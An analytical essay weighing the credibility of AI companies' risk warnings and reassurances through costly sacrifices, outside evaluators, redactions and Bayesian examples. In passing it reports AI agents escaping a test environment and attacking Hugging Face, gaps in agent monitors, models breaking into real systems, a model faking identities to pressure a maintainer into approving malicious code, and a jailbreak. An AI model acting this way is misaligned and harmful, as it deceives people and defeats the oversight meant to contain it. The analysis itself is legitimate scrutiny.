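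Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until another company had put out something similar. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used this as their example of a company giving something up, and counted the lost revenue as an installment cost. They wrote that by waiting, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. The Decoder quoted the passage in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

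They contrasted this with the system card that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, which described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers liked the card, but the three authors thought it did little to show that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the company had already started a race by releasing ChatGPT.

Amodei has since said that holding back Claude cost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Anthropic can hardly have expected so large a loss in 2022. The consumer market barely existed, and ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, which had launched it as a research preview. The delay is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic didn't want to start a race, but weak evidence of how much it would give up to avoid one.

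Toner sat on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote this praise of a competitor, and the consequences for her were probably worse than she expected. Fortune (2024) reported that she says matters with Altman came to a head after the paper appeared. According to The Decoder, Altman tried to get her removed from the board, partly by misrepresenting to some directors what others had said. He called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. The board fired him in November 2023, he returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

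### Equity and jobs

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left that April, which could have cost him $2 million, according to Alexander.

This was a good signal because an employee with no criticism to make could sign and lose nothing. In the end Kokotajlo didn't lose the money either. After the news site Vox reported the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the promise. But the strength of the signal depends on what he expected to lose, and he couldn't have counted on OpenAI's reversal when he refused.

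Kokotajlo then started a nonprofit to warn about AI, and in 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control. He is much better known now than he was at OpenAI, but it seems unlikely that he was after fame, since risking $2 million for it would have been a poor bet for a little-known researcher.

Coxon gave up money he had not yet earned. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. Alexander's estimate that he probably gave up millions depends on whether one counts pay for future work. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic had granted him $4 million in shares that vested evenly over four years. Staying two more months would have brought him $500,000, but he would have had to work another three and a half years for the rest. Most of the loss was therefore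 future pay, which anyone who quits a well-paid job gives up.

"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Mills. This directly answers the claim that such warnings are hype, but only in part, because he still owns shares in OpenAI. He could profit from his own thread if warnings of doom raise the value of AI companies, and lose money if they lower it. The shares therefore make him look more credible to people who already think that warnings hurt the companies, and less credible to people who think that warnings help them.

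Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably collected their shares before leaving. By that measure, Coxon gave up more than they did.

He also gained a large audience. His post passed 115 million views within about a day, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience at 100 million people (one person can account for several views). He could not have planned on that, since most resignation posts reach very few people. He also made at least one admission that weakened his story, telling Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Someone who wanted only attention would have had good reason to claim the opposite.

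Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is less clear. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he later said on a podcast that he had turned down close to $1 million in equity rather than sign the company's terms. He then published a long series of essays predicting superintelligence within the decade and founded an investment fund that bets on AI, which was managing more than $1.5 billion in 2025. He may not have been planning the fund when he refused to sign, but giving up equity doesn't prove that someone has no financial interest in their later predictions.

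The largest personal sacrifice by an executive may be one Amodei made in private. After firing Altman in 2023, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the chief executive job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach calls this the most expensive signal of credibility that Amodei could have sent. That seems too generous, because Amodei already ran a company he had co-founded and partly owned, while nearly all of OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit unless Altman came back. Declining would have been sensible even for someone who cared only about money. But it does count against the idea that he would take any route to the top of the industry.

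### Promises and releases

Companies' promises have constrained them less than the promises suggested. Anthropic's safety policy once included a commitment that could have stopped it from releasing a model. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this with goals that the company publishes and grades itself on, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

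Kaplan has a point that one company's pause might just hand the lead to a less careful one. But competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise that lapses when keeping it would hurt the company isn't much of a signal. Breaking it seems to have brought Anthropic some bad press, and within four months investors had valued the company at $965 billion. In his November essay, Amodei made a newer promise that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't test that promise, because it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes.

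Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos in April 2026 is more persuasive. *The Deferral Trap* describes the 244-page system card the company published for the model. Anthropic also gave selected technology partners access so they could fix weaknesses in their software before other developers had models equally good at hacking.

Marcus sees this as part of a "scare, hype, release" routine that AI companies have followed for seven years. The first instance was presumably GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. The later release of a withheld model doesn't settle whether he is right, because a company that wanted to give defenders a head start would also release the model afterward. Evidence of what the partners did with the time, such as how many serious flaws they fixed before June, would help. The safeguards on the public version were a continuing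 but small sacrifice. Claude Fable 5 passes sensitive requests about hacking to a weaker model, which Anthropic said happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The timing of that release is harder to reconcile with the warnings. In early June, Anthropic published a paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark calling for an internationally coordinated "slowdown or pause" in frontier development. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, the day before Amodei's essay on AI policy. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised paying programmers' weekly usage limits by 50% until mid-July, while OpenAI gave business customers two free months of its coding tool. OpenAI filed to go public on 8 June, the same day Altman proposed his international body.

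Anthropic had asked for a coordinated slowdown. Its continued model launches are poor evidence of whether it wants one, because it could want a slowdown and still launch models until one is agreed, and a company that didn't want one would also keep launching.

### OpenAI's training pause

On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, and it voluntarily suspended any Astra work that lacked stronger security. 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

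On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was about to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. "We care very deeply about AI safety," Altman wrote in a post quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), adding that OpenAI would act alone until the whole field agreed on standards.

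OpenAI's pause came at a bad time for its business. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some shareholders were disappointed with the company's second quarter. Revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion, but the operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion over the same three months. Days before the pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made pausing unnecessary, so OpenAI could not expect its main competitor to wait.

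OpenAI also accepted a continuing expense. It estimated that its new monitoring system, which should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, uses extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing it monitors. If OpenAI keeps the system running, this installment cost will last much longer than a two-week pause. A company that was only pretending to be cautious would have reason to drop the system once reporters lost interest.

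Others were suspicious. 财联社 introduced the announcement as American AI companies' latest fashion for showing off their models. 刘 describes commenters who wondered whether a safety pause might become a standard excuse for stopping a training run that was going badly. That is a good objection, because outsiders can't tell the two kinds of pause apart and a company gives up little by stopping a failing run. Altman also said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. An improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

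Toner called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Her view deserves some weight because she had voted to fire Altman. She argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long the delay.

Gil Luria, the analyst who pointed out in September that no company had announced a halt to training, told Roytburg that either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow. He was asking whether demand for chips would fall, and OpenAI's August pause hardly matters to that question because it covered only some of one company's training. But a partial pause can be evidence of a company's beliefs if the company gives up enough by pausing, even if it makes no difference to Nvidia.

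### Admitting outside examiners

Anthropic has begun to act on its decision to admit embedded evaluators. On 18 September, six days after Amodei made the promise, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). For Anthropic that is about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of the $65 billion annual revenue rate it had reached by the end of July.

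The money is therefore a minor part of the sacrifice. The arrangement also has an obvious flaw, because Anthropic is paying Accenture, the firm that will judge it. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has reasons not to frighten them.

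METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is a more independent examiner. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees' and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Anthropic can't veto the METR team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

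Admitting outside examiners is weaker evidence that an AI company is careful if the company can remove findings before publication. Suppose, with invented figures, that a damaging report would cost a company $5 billion and a reputation for openness is worth $1 billion. A careful company thinks there is a 5% chance that examiners will find something damaging, so it expects to lose $250 million and gains by letting them in. A careless company puts the chance at 40%, expects to lose $2 billion, and keeps them out. The public can then tell the two apart by whether they admit examiners. But if companies can remove three-quarters of the damaging findings, the expected loss falls to about $60 million for the careful company and $500 million for the careless one. Both now gain by admitting examiners, so the public learns nothing from the decision.

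Anthropic has a legitimate reason to want some findings removed, since details of how it trains models could help criminals or competitors. But if METR can say publicly how much Anthropic removed and whether the missing material would have changed METR's conclusions, a careless company would have trouble using redactions to hide problems.

### Penalties from the government

Warnings might also hurt a company by provoking the government. The most likely example is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own noncitizen employees. The company withdrew both models. *The Munition in Every Press Release* reports that the department has never published its letter, and argues that Anthropic's own safety branding may have given the government its legal case.

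The immediate trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Fable would refuse to hack a server, but it would look for security flaws in code a user asked it to fix, and an attacker could then exploit those flaws. *AI #173* contends that Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 easily found the same flaws. If so, the jailbreak alone doesn't explain why officials acted against only Anthropic's newest models, and the earlier warnings about Mythos probably contributed.

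But by the same account, officials were also annoyed when Amodei explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. They complained to him in a call that he didn't take the problem seriously enough. He had told Washington in April that a model was too dangerous to release, so he was poorly placed to persuade officials in June that a similar one was safe.

Anthropic probably didn't expect the order. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that two days earlier, Amodei had asked for a law letting the government block dangerous models, but he wanted mandatory testing first. A company that expected officials to block its models within the week would hardly have launched them. The order was therefore more an accident than a sacrifice Anthropic had chosen to make, so it adds little credibility to what the company said before June.

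The order does add credibility to what Anthropic said afterward. When Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, he knew that this administration was willing to pull his products from the market on short notice. The risk was perhaps smaller than it sounds, since the department lifted its restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic's sales kept growing through the summer. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes that decision as part of a run of reversals.

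The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have resulted less from the companies' warnings than from safety incidents and, perhaps, reassurances that customers relied on. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency began the inquiry in the summer, when both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. It polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and a company is more likely to deceive customers by calling a product safe than by calling it dangerous.

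The companies could have foreseen some of this when they decided to disclose the incidents. Anthropic reported three of its own in July, admitting that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Those admissions gave investigators something specific to ask about, which a general warning about extinction doesn't do, so they are better evidence of candor than most of what its executives have said about the future.

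Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk. The refusal endangered a contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's standing with the administration. This is good evidence that the company will accept losses to keep some limits on how customers use its models. It is hardly evidence about catastrophic risk, because someone who thought AI could never escape human control might still object to both uses.

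### What safety earns

These sacrifices have to be weighed against what the companies gain from them, and Amodei has openly described one gain. In his November essay, he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was why they chose Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

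Anthropic's reputation could be worth a lot in hiring, because skilled researchers are among the scarcest things an AI company needs. If it lets Anthropic hire 1,000 people a year who would otherwise have demanded $100,000 more each, the company would save $100 million annually, about half of what it expects to spend on the evaluation partnership with Accenture. The hiring figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that some of Anthropic's costs are reducible in the CSET sense.

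Amodei also writes in the essay that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points". Both claims can be true, even of the same decision, since a practice can lose customers and attract researchers. But when his race to the top works, competitors copy a practice for selfish reasons, and outsiders can no longer use it to tell which companies are sincere.

OpenAI's pause may have helped the company keep staff. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and several others who had worked on safety or ethics left around that time. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, the pause benefited OpenAI whatever Sam Altman believes about the danger.

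## How far to believe reassurances from the same sources

AI companies issue reassurances as well as warnings. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, for example, it also told its staff and the public that it had the danger under control. Deciding how far to believe the warnings mostly settles how far to believe the reassurances.

### What each reading implies

The listener again thinks there is a 20% chance that catastrophic risk from AI is high. Speaker A loses by warning and speaker B gains by it, but now each reassures the listener instead. For simplicity, this example assumes that a speaker who doesn't warn always reassures, so the reassurance rates below follow from the warning rates used earlier.

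| Who is speaking | Reassures if risk is high | Reassures if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who loses by warning | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 15% |
| B, who gains by warning | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Equally likely to be A or B | 37.5% | 59% | 0.64 | 14% |

A reassurance is very weak evidence of low risk if the speaker would probably have given it even if risk were high. It is much stronger evidence if the speaker had a reason to sound the alarm and didn't. A listener who can't tell which kind of speaker this is should treat the reassurance almost as if it came from the first kind, because they reassure far more often.

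A critic who thinks warnings benefit AI companies should discount warnings from their executives but give weight to reassurances, which would go against the executives' interest. In November 2023, six months after signing the statement on extinction, Altman said he didn't think we would all go extinct. Anyone who thought his signature was marketing should have found the later remark quite comforting. To dismiss both as self-serving, a critic would have to explain how Altman gained by raising the fear of extinction and also by calming it. Perhaps his interests changed in those six months, or he was talking to different people, but the critic would need to show that.

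People who trust the warnings also have to judge reassurances by the same standard. If Amodei's fear is credible because voicing it hurts Anthropic, his optimism, which helps the company, deserves very little credit, even from people who like him.

The critic has a better defense when the two statements concern different things. "AI is dangerous" and "our model is safe" can both be profitable, as a locksmith gains from both fear of burglars and confidence in the locks. Suppose a company would call its model safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it weren't. A listener who put the chance that the model was unsafe at 20% would lower it only to 19% after hearing the assurance. On all three readings of the warnings, a company gains by calling its own product safe, so listeners can discount that claim heavily without first settling the argument about motives.

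Real speakers can also stay silent, which makes some reassurances stronger evidence than A's appears to be in the table. An executive who loses by warning but dislikes lying might, if risk is high, warn 30% of the time, say nothing 40% of the time and reassure 30% of the time. If risk is low, the figures might be 2%, 8% and 90%. A reassurance from this executive would lower the listener's estimate of the chance that risk is high from 20% to about 8%, and a refusal to comment would raise it to about 56%. But company lawyers advise silence for many reasons, so a real "no comment" deserves much less weight than that.

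### Taking a company's statement apart

Justice O'Connor's method in *Williamson*, which credits only the remarks that hurt the speaker, works well on Amodei's essay of 30 November. Amodei writes there that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

Amodei loses nothing by making the concession in that sentence, because nobody believes the risks could be zero, but he badly needs the reassurance. Mowshowitz observes that Amodei "has to take this position", since only it can justify Anthropic's strategy of building AI to make the industry more careful. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts the claim without arguing for it, but grants that it contains some truth, because careless developers can certainly make the risks worse and safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems.

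The same essay contains admissions that do go against Amodei's interest. He writes that his strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which is awkward for the head of the leading company to say when he is asking everyone to slow down. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, so by his own account Anthropic could pursue it from second place and speed up the industry less. Readers can take these remarks largely at face value, but they don't make the sentence about very small risks any more likely to be true.

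One sentence can include both a remark that hurts the speaker's company and one that helps it. When Amodei conceded in September that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, the admission hurt the company, but the claim that they were less severe helped it at a competitor's expense, so that claim needs separate evidence.

Amodei's November reassurance is also conditional. He wrote that the risks can be very small if people choose well, but he didn't predict that they will. Nolan reported in October that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, so "very small" doesn't describe his overall estimate. Suppose he thinks the chance is 1% if companies and governments choose well and 40% if they choose badly (both figures are invented). He would then have to put the chance of bad choices at about 23% to reach 10% overall, and at about 62% to reach 25%.

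Under O'Connor's method, a self-serving remark gains no credibility from the admissions around it, though it may still be true. The other side couldn't question Harris, but outsiders can sometimes check an AI company's claims.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR but was writing for herself, describes the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She says Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI, rather than extra computing power, plausibly explains the difference.

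In the public version of its 14 August 2026 risk report, which covers the months to mid-July, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's evaluators also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

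METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted material, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. In a share filing that week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, because of the capabilities it expected in future models rather than those it had observed in current ones.

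Anthropic's public sentence in August was true by its own best estimate, but it left out the uncertainty in that estimate, which mattered because 2 was the number in the policy. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined a speedup of 1.3.

Cotra estimates that a speedup near 2 in overall AI progress implies that research labor has sped up about 10 times. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and experiments that use computing power. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra's estimate is higher because new ideas get harder to find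 as researchers use up the easy ones.

The August report is also hard to explain as hype. That AI is building its own successors is about the most impressive claim an AI company can make, yet Anthropic played it down. Four weeks later, Amodei told a much larger audience that AI was advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of AI's own contribution. METR's findings fit his warning better than they fit the report's calmer sentence. Outsiders' forecasts were less accurate than either statement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

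### The redactions in METR's own assessment

The review came out alongside a longer study of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. METR placed evaluators inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models.

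Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main analysis of test scores gave 1.9, but other assumptions, most of which fit the data about as well, gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup.

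The public can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It did so, and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

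Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said its new arrangement with evaluators was meant to have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks of its models, and had warned that it couldn't publish everything. In November the public got METR's conclusions but only a minority of the evidence that mattered most.

Anthropic said it was redacting confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive, Brinsa reports. His argument is reasonable but also suits Anthropic, so it matters whether the missing evidence would make the danger look greater or smaller. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the one it could publish. If he is right, the redactions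 made the danger look less well established than the evaluators think it is. He credits Anthropic for allowing the study at all and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version, which would let lawmakers check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic withdrew this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Amodei had written in September that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks and informing the public about them. Computing power isn't the same as effort, but the split would have been one of the few numbers anyone could use to check his claim. METR could probably have confirmed a rough range without revealing anything useful to competitors.

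Some critics don't think METR is independent enough for any of this to count. Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". METR's disclosures partly support the critics. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. It took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of the company's models for the study.

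METR's criticisms of Anthropic are fairly credible because they put its access at risk. Its agreement that the July models posed little catastrophic risk deserves some doubt because it helps METR stay on good terms with the company. But people who join a group that looks for dangerous abilities in AI are seldom inclined to play them down, so a "low" risk verdict from METR deserves much more weight than the same verdict from Anthropic.

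### Earlier assurances and how they fared

METR had also examined Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, which argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model at the time, automating research. In its review that May, METR (2026) accepted this conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the research alone. By the autumn, METR was finding roughly that kind of speedup at Anthropic.

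Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR from Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But evaluators who see only a company's own account can't check whether the facts in it are right, only whether the company's conclusions follow from them.

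Anthropic disclosed a different failure in the August report. In May 2025, it first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, the filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and that it changed a past risk rating for the worse after disclosing it.

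An Anthropic employee who told a customer during those eleven months that the filters covered everything would have been sincere but wrong, and no analysis of motives could have revealed the mistake. Anthropic reported the gap against its own interest, which makes the report credible. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gives the company credit for alarming disclosures that it didn't have to make, provided that it is not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't rule that out from the company's own document.

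A different kind of assurance failed in July 2026. When a company runs powerful agents in a test environment, it relies on the environment to contain them and on its staff to notice quickly if it doesn't. People outside the company rely on this too, usually without having been promised it. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent three weeks inside OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that they found weaknesses in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents on and before 21 July. OpenAI has said that it fixed the weaknesses affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

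A clean safety record, which OpenAI might truthfully have claimed before July, is less reassuring than it sounds. If a company has run 1,000 tests without an escape, it can be 95% confident only that the escape rate is below about 0.3%. At 10,000 tests a year, it could still have up to about 30 escapes. This estimate also assumes that next year's agents will behave like last year's, though they are likely to be much more capable.

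Anthropic has had more trouble since its models first broke into outside systems during tests. It disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code during a test run by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. The case doesn't refute Amodei's claim that Anthropic's incidents were less severe than OpenAI's, but it makes the comparison less reassuring.

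Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a trial assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might turn against them. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the four had removed information important to its conclusions. Companies can therefore accept some outside checks without hiding most of the evidence, at least on questions that reveal less about how they train models.

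### What earns a reassurance weight

A reassurance should count for more if someone could show that it was false. Amodei's claim about the right choices is almost impossible to disprove, because if a catastrophe happened, he could conclude that somebody had chosen badly. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is much better because it gives a quantity and a limit, so METR could find fault with it. It would be a mistake to judge companies only by how often outsiders find fault with their claims, because companies that make precise claims will look worse than those that make vague ones.

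A reassurance is also more believable if an outsider has seen the same evidence as the company. In the earlier example, a company called its model safe 95% of the time when it was safe and 90% of the time when it wasn't, so the listener learned almost nothing. Suppose the company now needs an examiner's agreement to make that claim, and as a result it calls an unsafe model safe only 30% of the time. Hearing the claim then lowers the listener's estimate that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 7%. The examiner must be able to compare the public statement with the private one. METR could do this, and the doubt missing from the public statement appeared only in the private one. The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord could make the same comparison for more of the industry if the standards for them require it.

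A penalty for false statements could have a similar effect by making executives more careful. Anthropic now has public shareholders who can sue if it misleads them, and the Federal Trade Commission can act if it deceives customers. But these penalties don't cover statements that are literally true but leave out the doubts, like the one in the August report, and they barely apply to opinions about the distant future. They may also lead companies to publish less. Anthropic's risk reports are useful partly because they include much that a cautious lawyer would have cut.

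Even an honest company's assurance is no more reliable than the company's own knowledge. Suppose a company never lies, but its tests miss a fifth of unsafe models. If a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, the company's assurance should lower that estimate only to about 5%. The eleven months without filters suggest that such mistakes are not rare, which is a good reason to check how accurate a company's past assurances have been.

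| Reassurance | Could anyone show it was false? | Who has checked it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026: very low risk from AI automating research | Partly | METR | Accepted the conclusion, found the evidence inadequate |
| Anthropic, August 2026: research sped up, but by less than 2 times | Yes | METR, with the private version | Found it understated |
| Anthropic, August 2026: low catastrophic risk from its July models | Partly | METR | Agreed |
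| OpenAI, 2026: fixed the monitoring weaknesses that affected its working systems | Yes | METR has not verified it | Unknown |
| Amodei, November 2026: the right choices can make the risks very small | Hardly | Nobody | Unknown |

Anthropic's record on the main question, the level of catastrophic risk, has been good so far, in that METR twice agreed with it. Its mistakes on the details (the survey answer, the speedup and the filters) seem to have leaned toward reassurance, but that could be a coincidence. If each mistake were equally likely to lean either way, all three would lean toward reassurance one time in eight. Reviewers were also looking for understated dangers, and nobody keeps a matching list of exaggerated ones. If Gary Marcus is right that Anthropic oversold the danger of Mythos, that would be a mistake in the other direction.

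The table has more entries for Anthropic than for OpenAI partly because METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. A company with no recorded mistakes may never have let outsiders review its reports, so it would be unfair to trust it more than Anthropic because of its clean record.

### Reassurers outside the frontier companies

People who don't run frontier AI companies can also gain by calming the public. Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% on the first trading morning after Amodei called for a slowdown, and export controls would cost it sales in China. So when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, agrees that there is too much alarm about AI, he is in the position of speaker A, who loses by warning.

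Huang also knows less than A was assumed to know. He can see orders for chips, but he doesn't train the models that worry Amodei, and Nvidia's customers have little reason to show him their unreleased ones. The earlier version of A, who judged the danger correctly 80% of the time when it was high and 70% of the time when it was low, fits him better. A reassurance from that speaker lowers the listener's estimate only from 20% to about 17%. Yann LeCun's reassurances should also count for less because his company is betting on a rival kind of AI, though he knows the technology much better than Huang does.

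A listener who discounts Huang's reassurance keeps roughly the view of AI risk they held before hearing it. People who argue that the danger must be real because those who deny it make money from AI make the same mistake as critics who dismiss the danger because Anthropic profits from talking about it.

David Sacks, who invests in startups, also has money at stake. But much of what he has said concerns Anthropic's motives rather than the danger. Even if the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop", as he and his co-hosts suggested, AI could still be dangerous. If Anthropic gains by spreading fear, then it is speaker B, and its statement that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe is good evidence that the risk was low. Sacks could quote that statement in his favor. METR's finding that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was speeding up its research would be harder for him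 to explain, since a company spreading fear for profit would have had reason to exaggerate the speedup.
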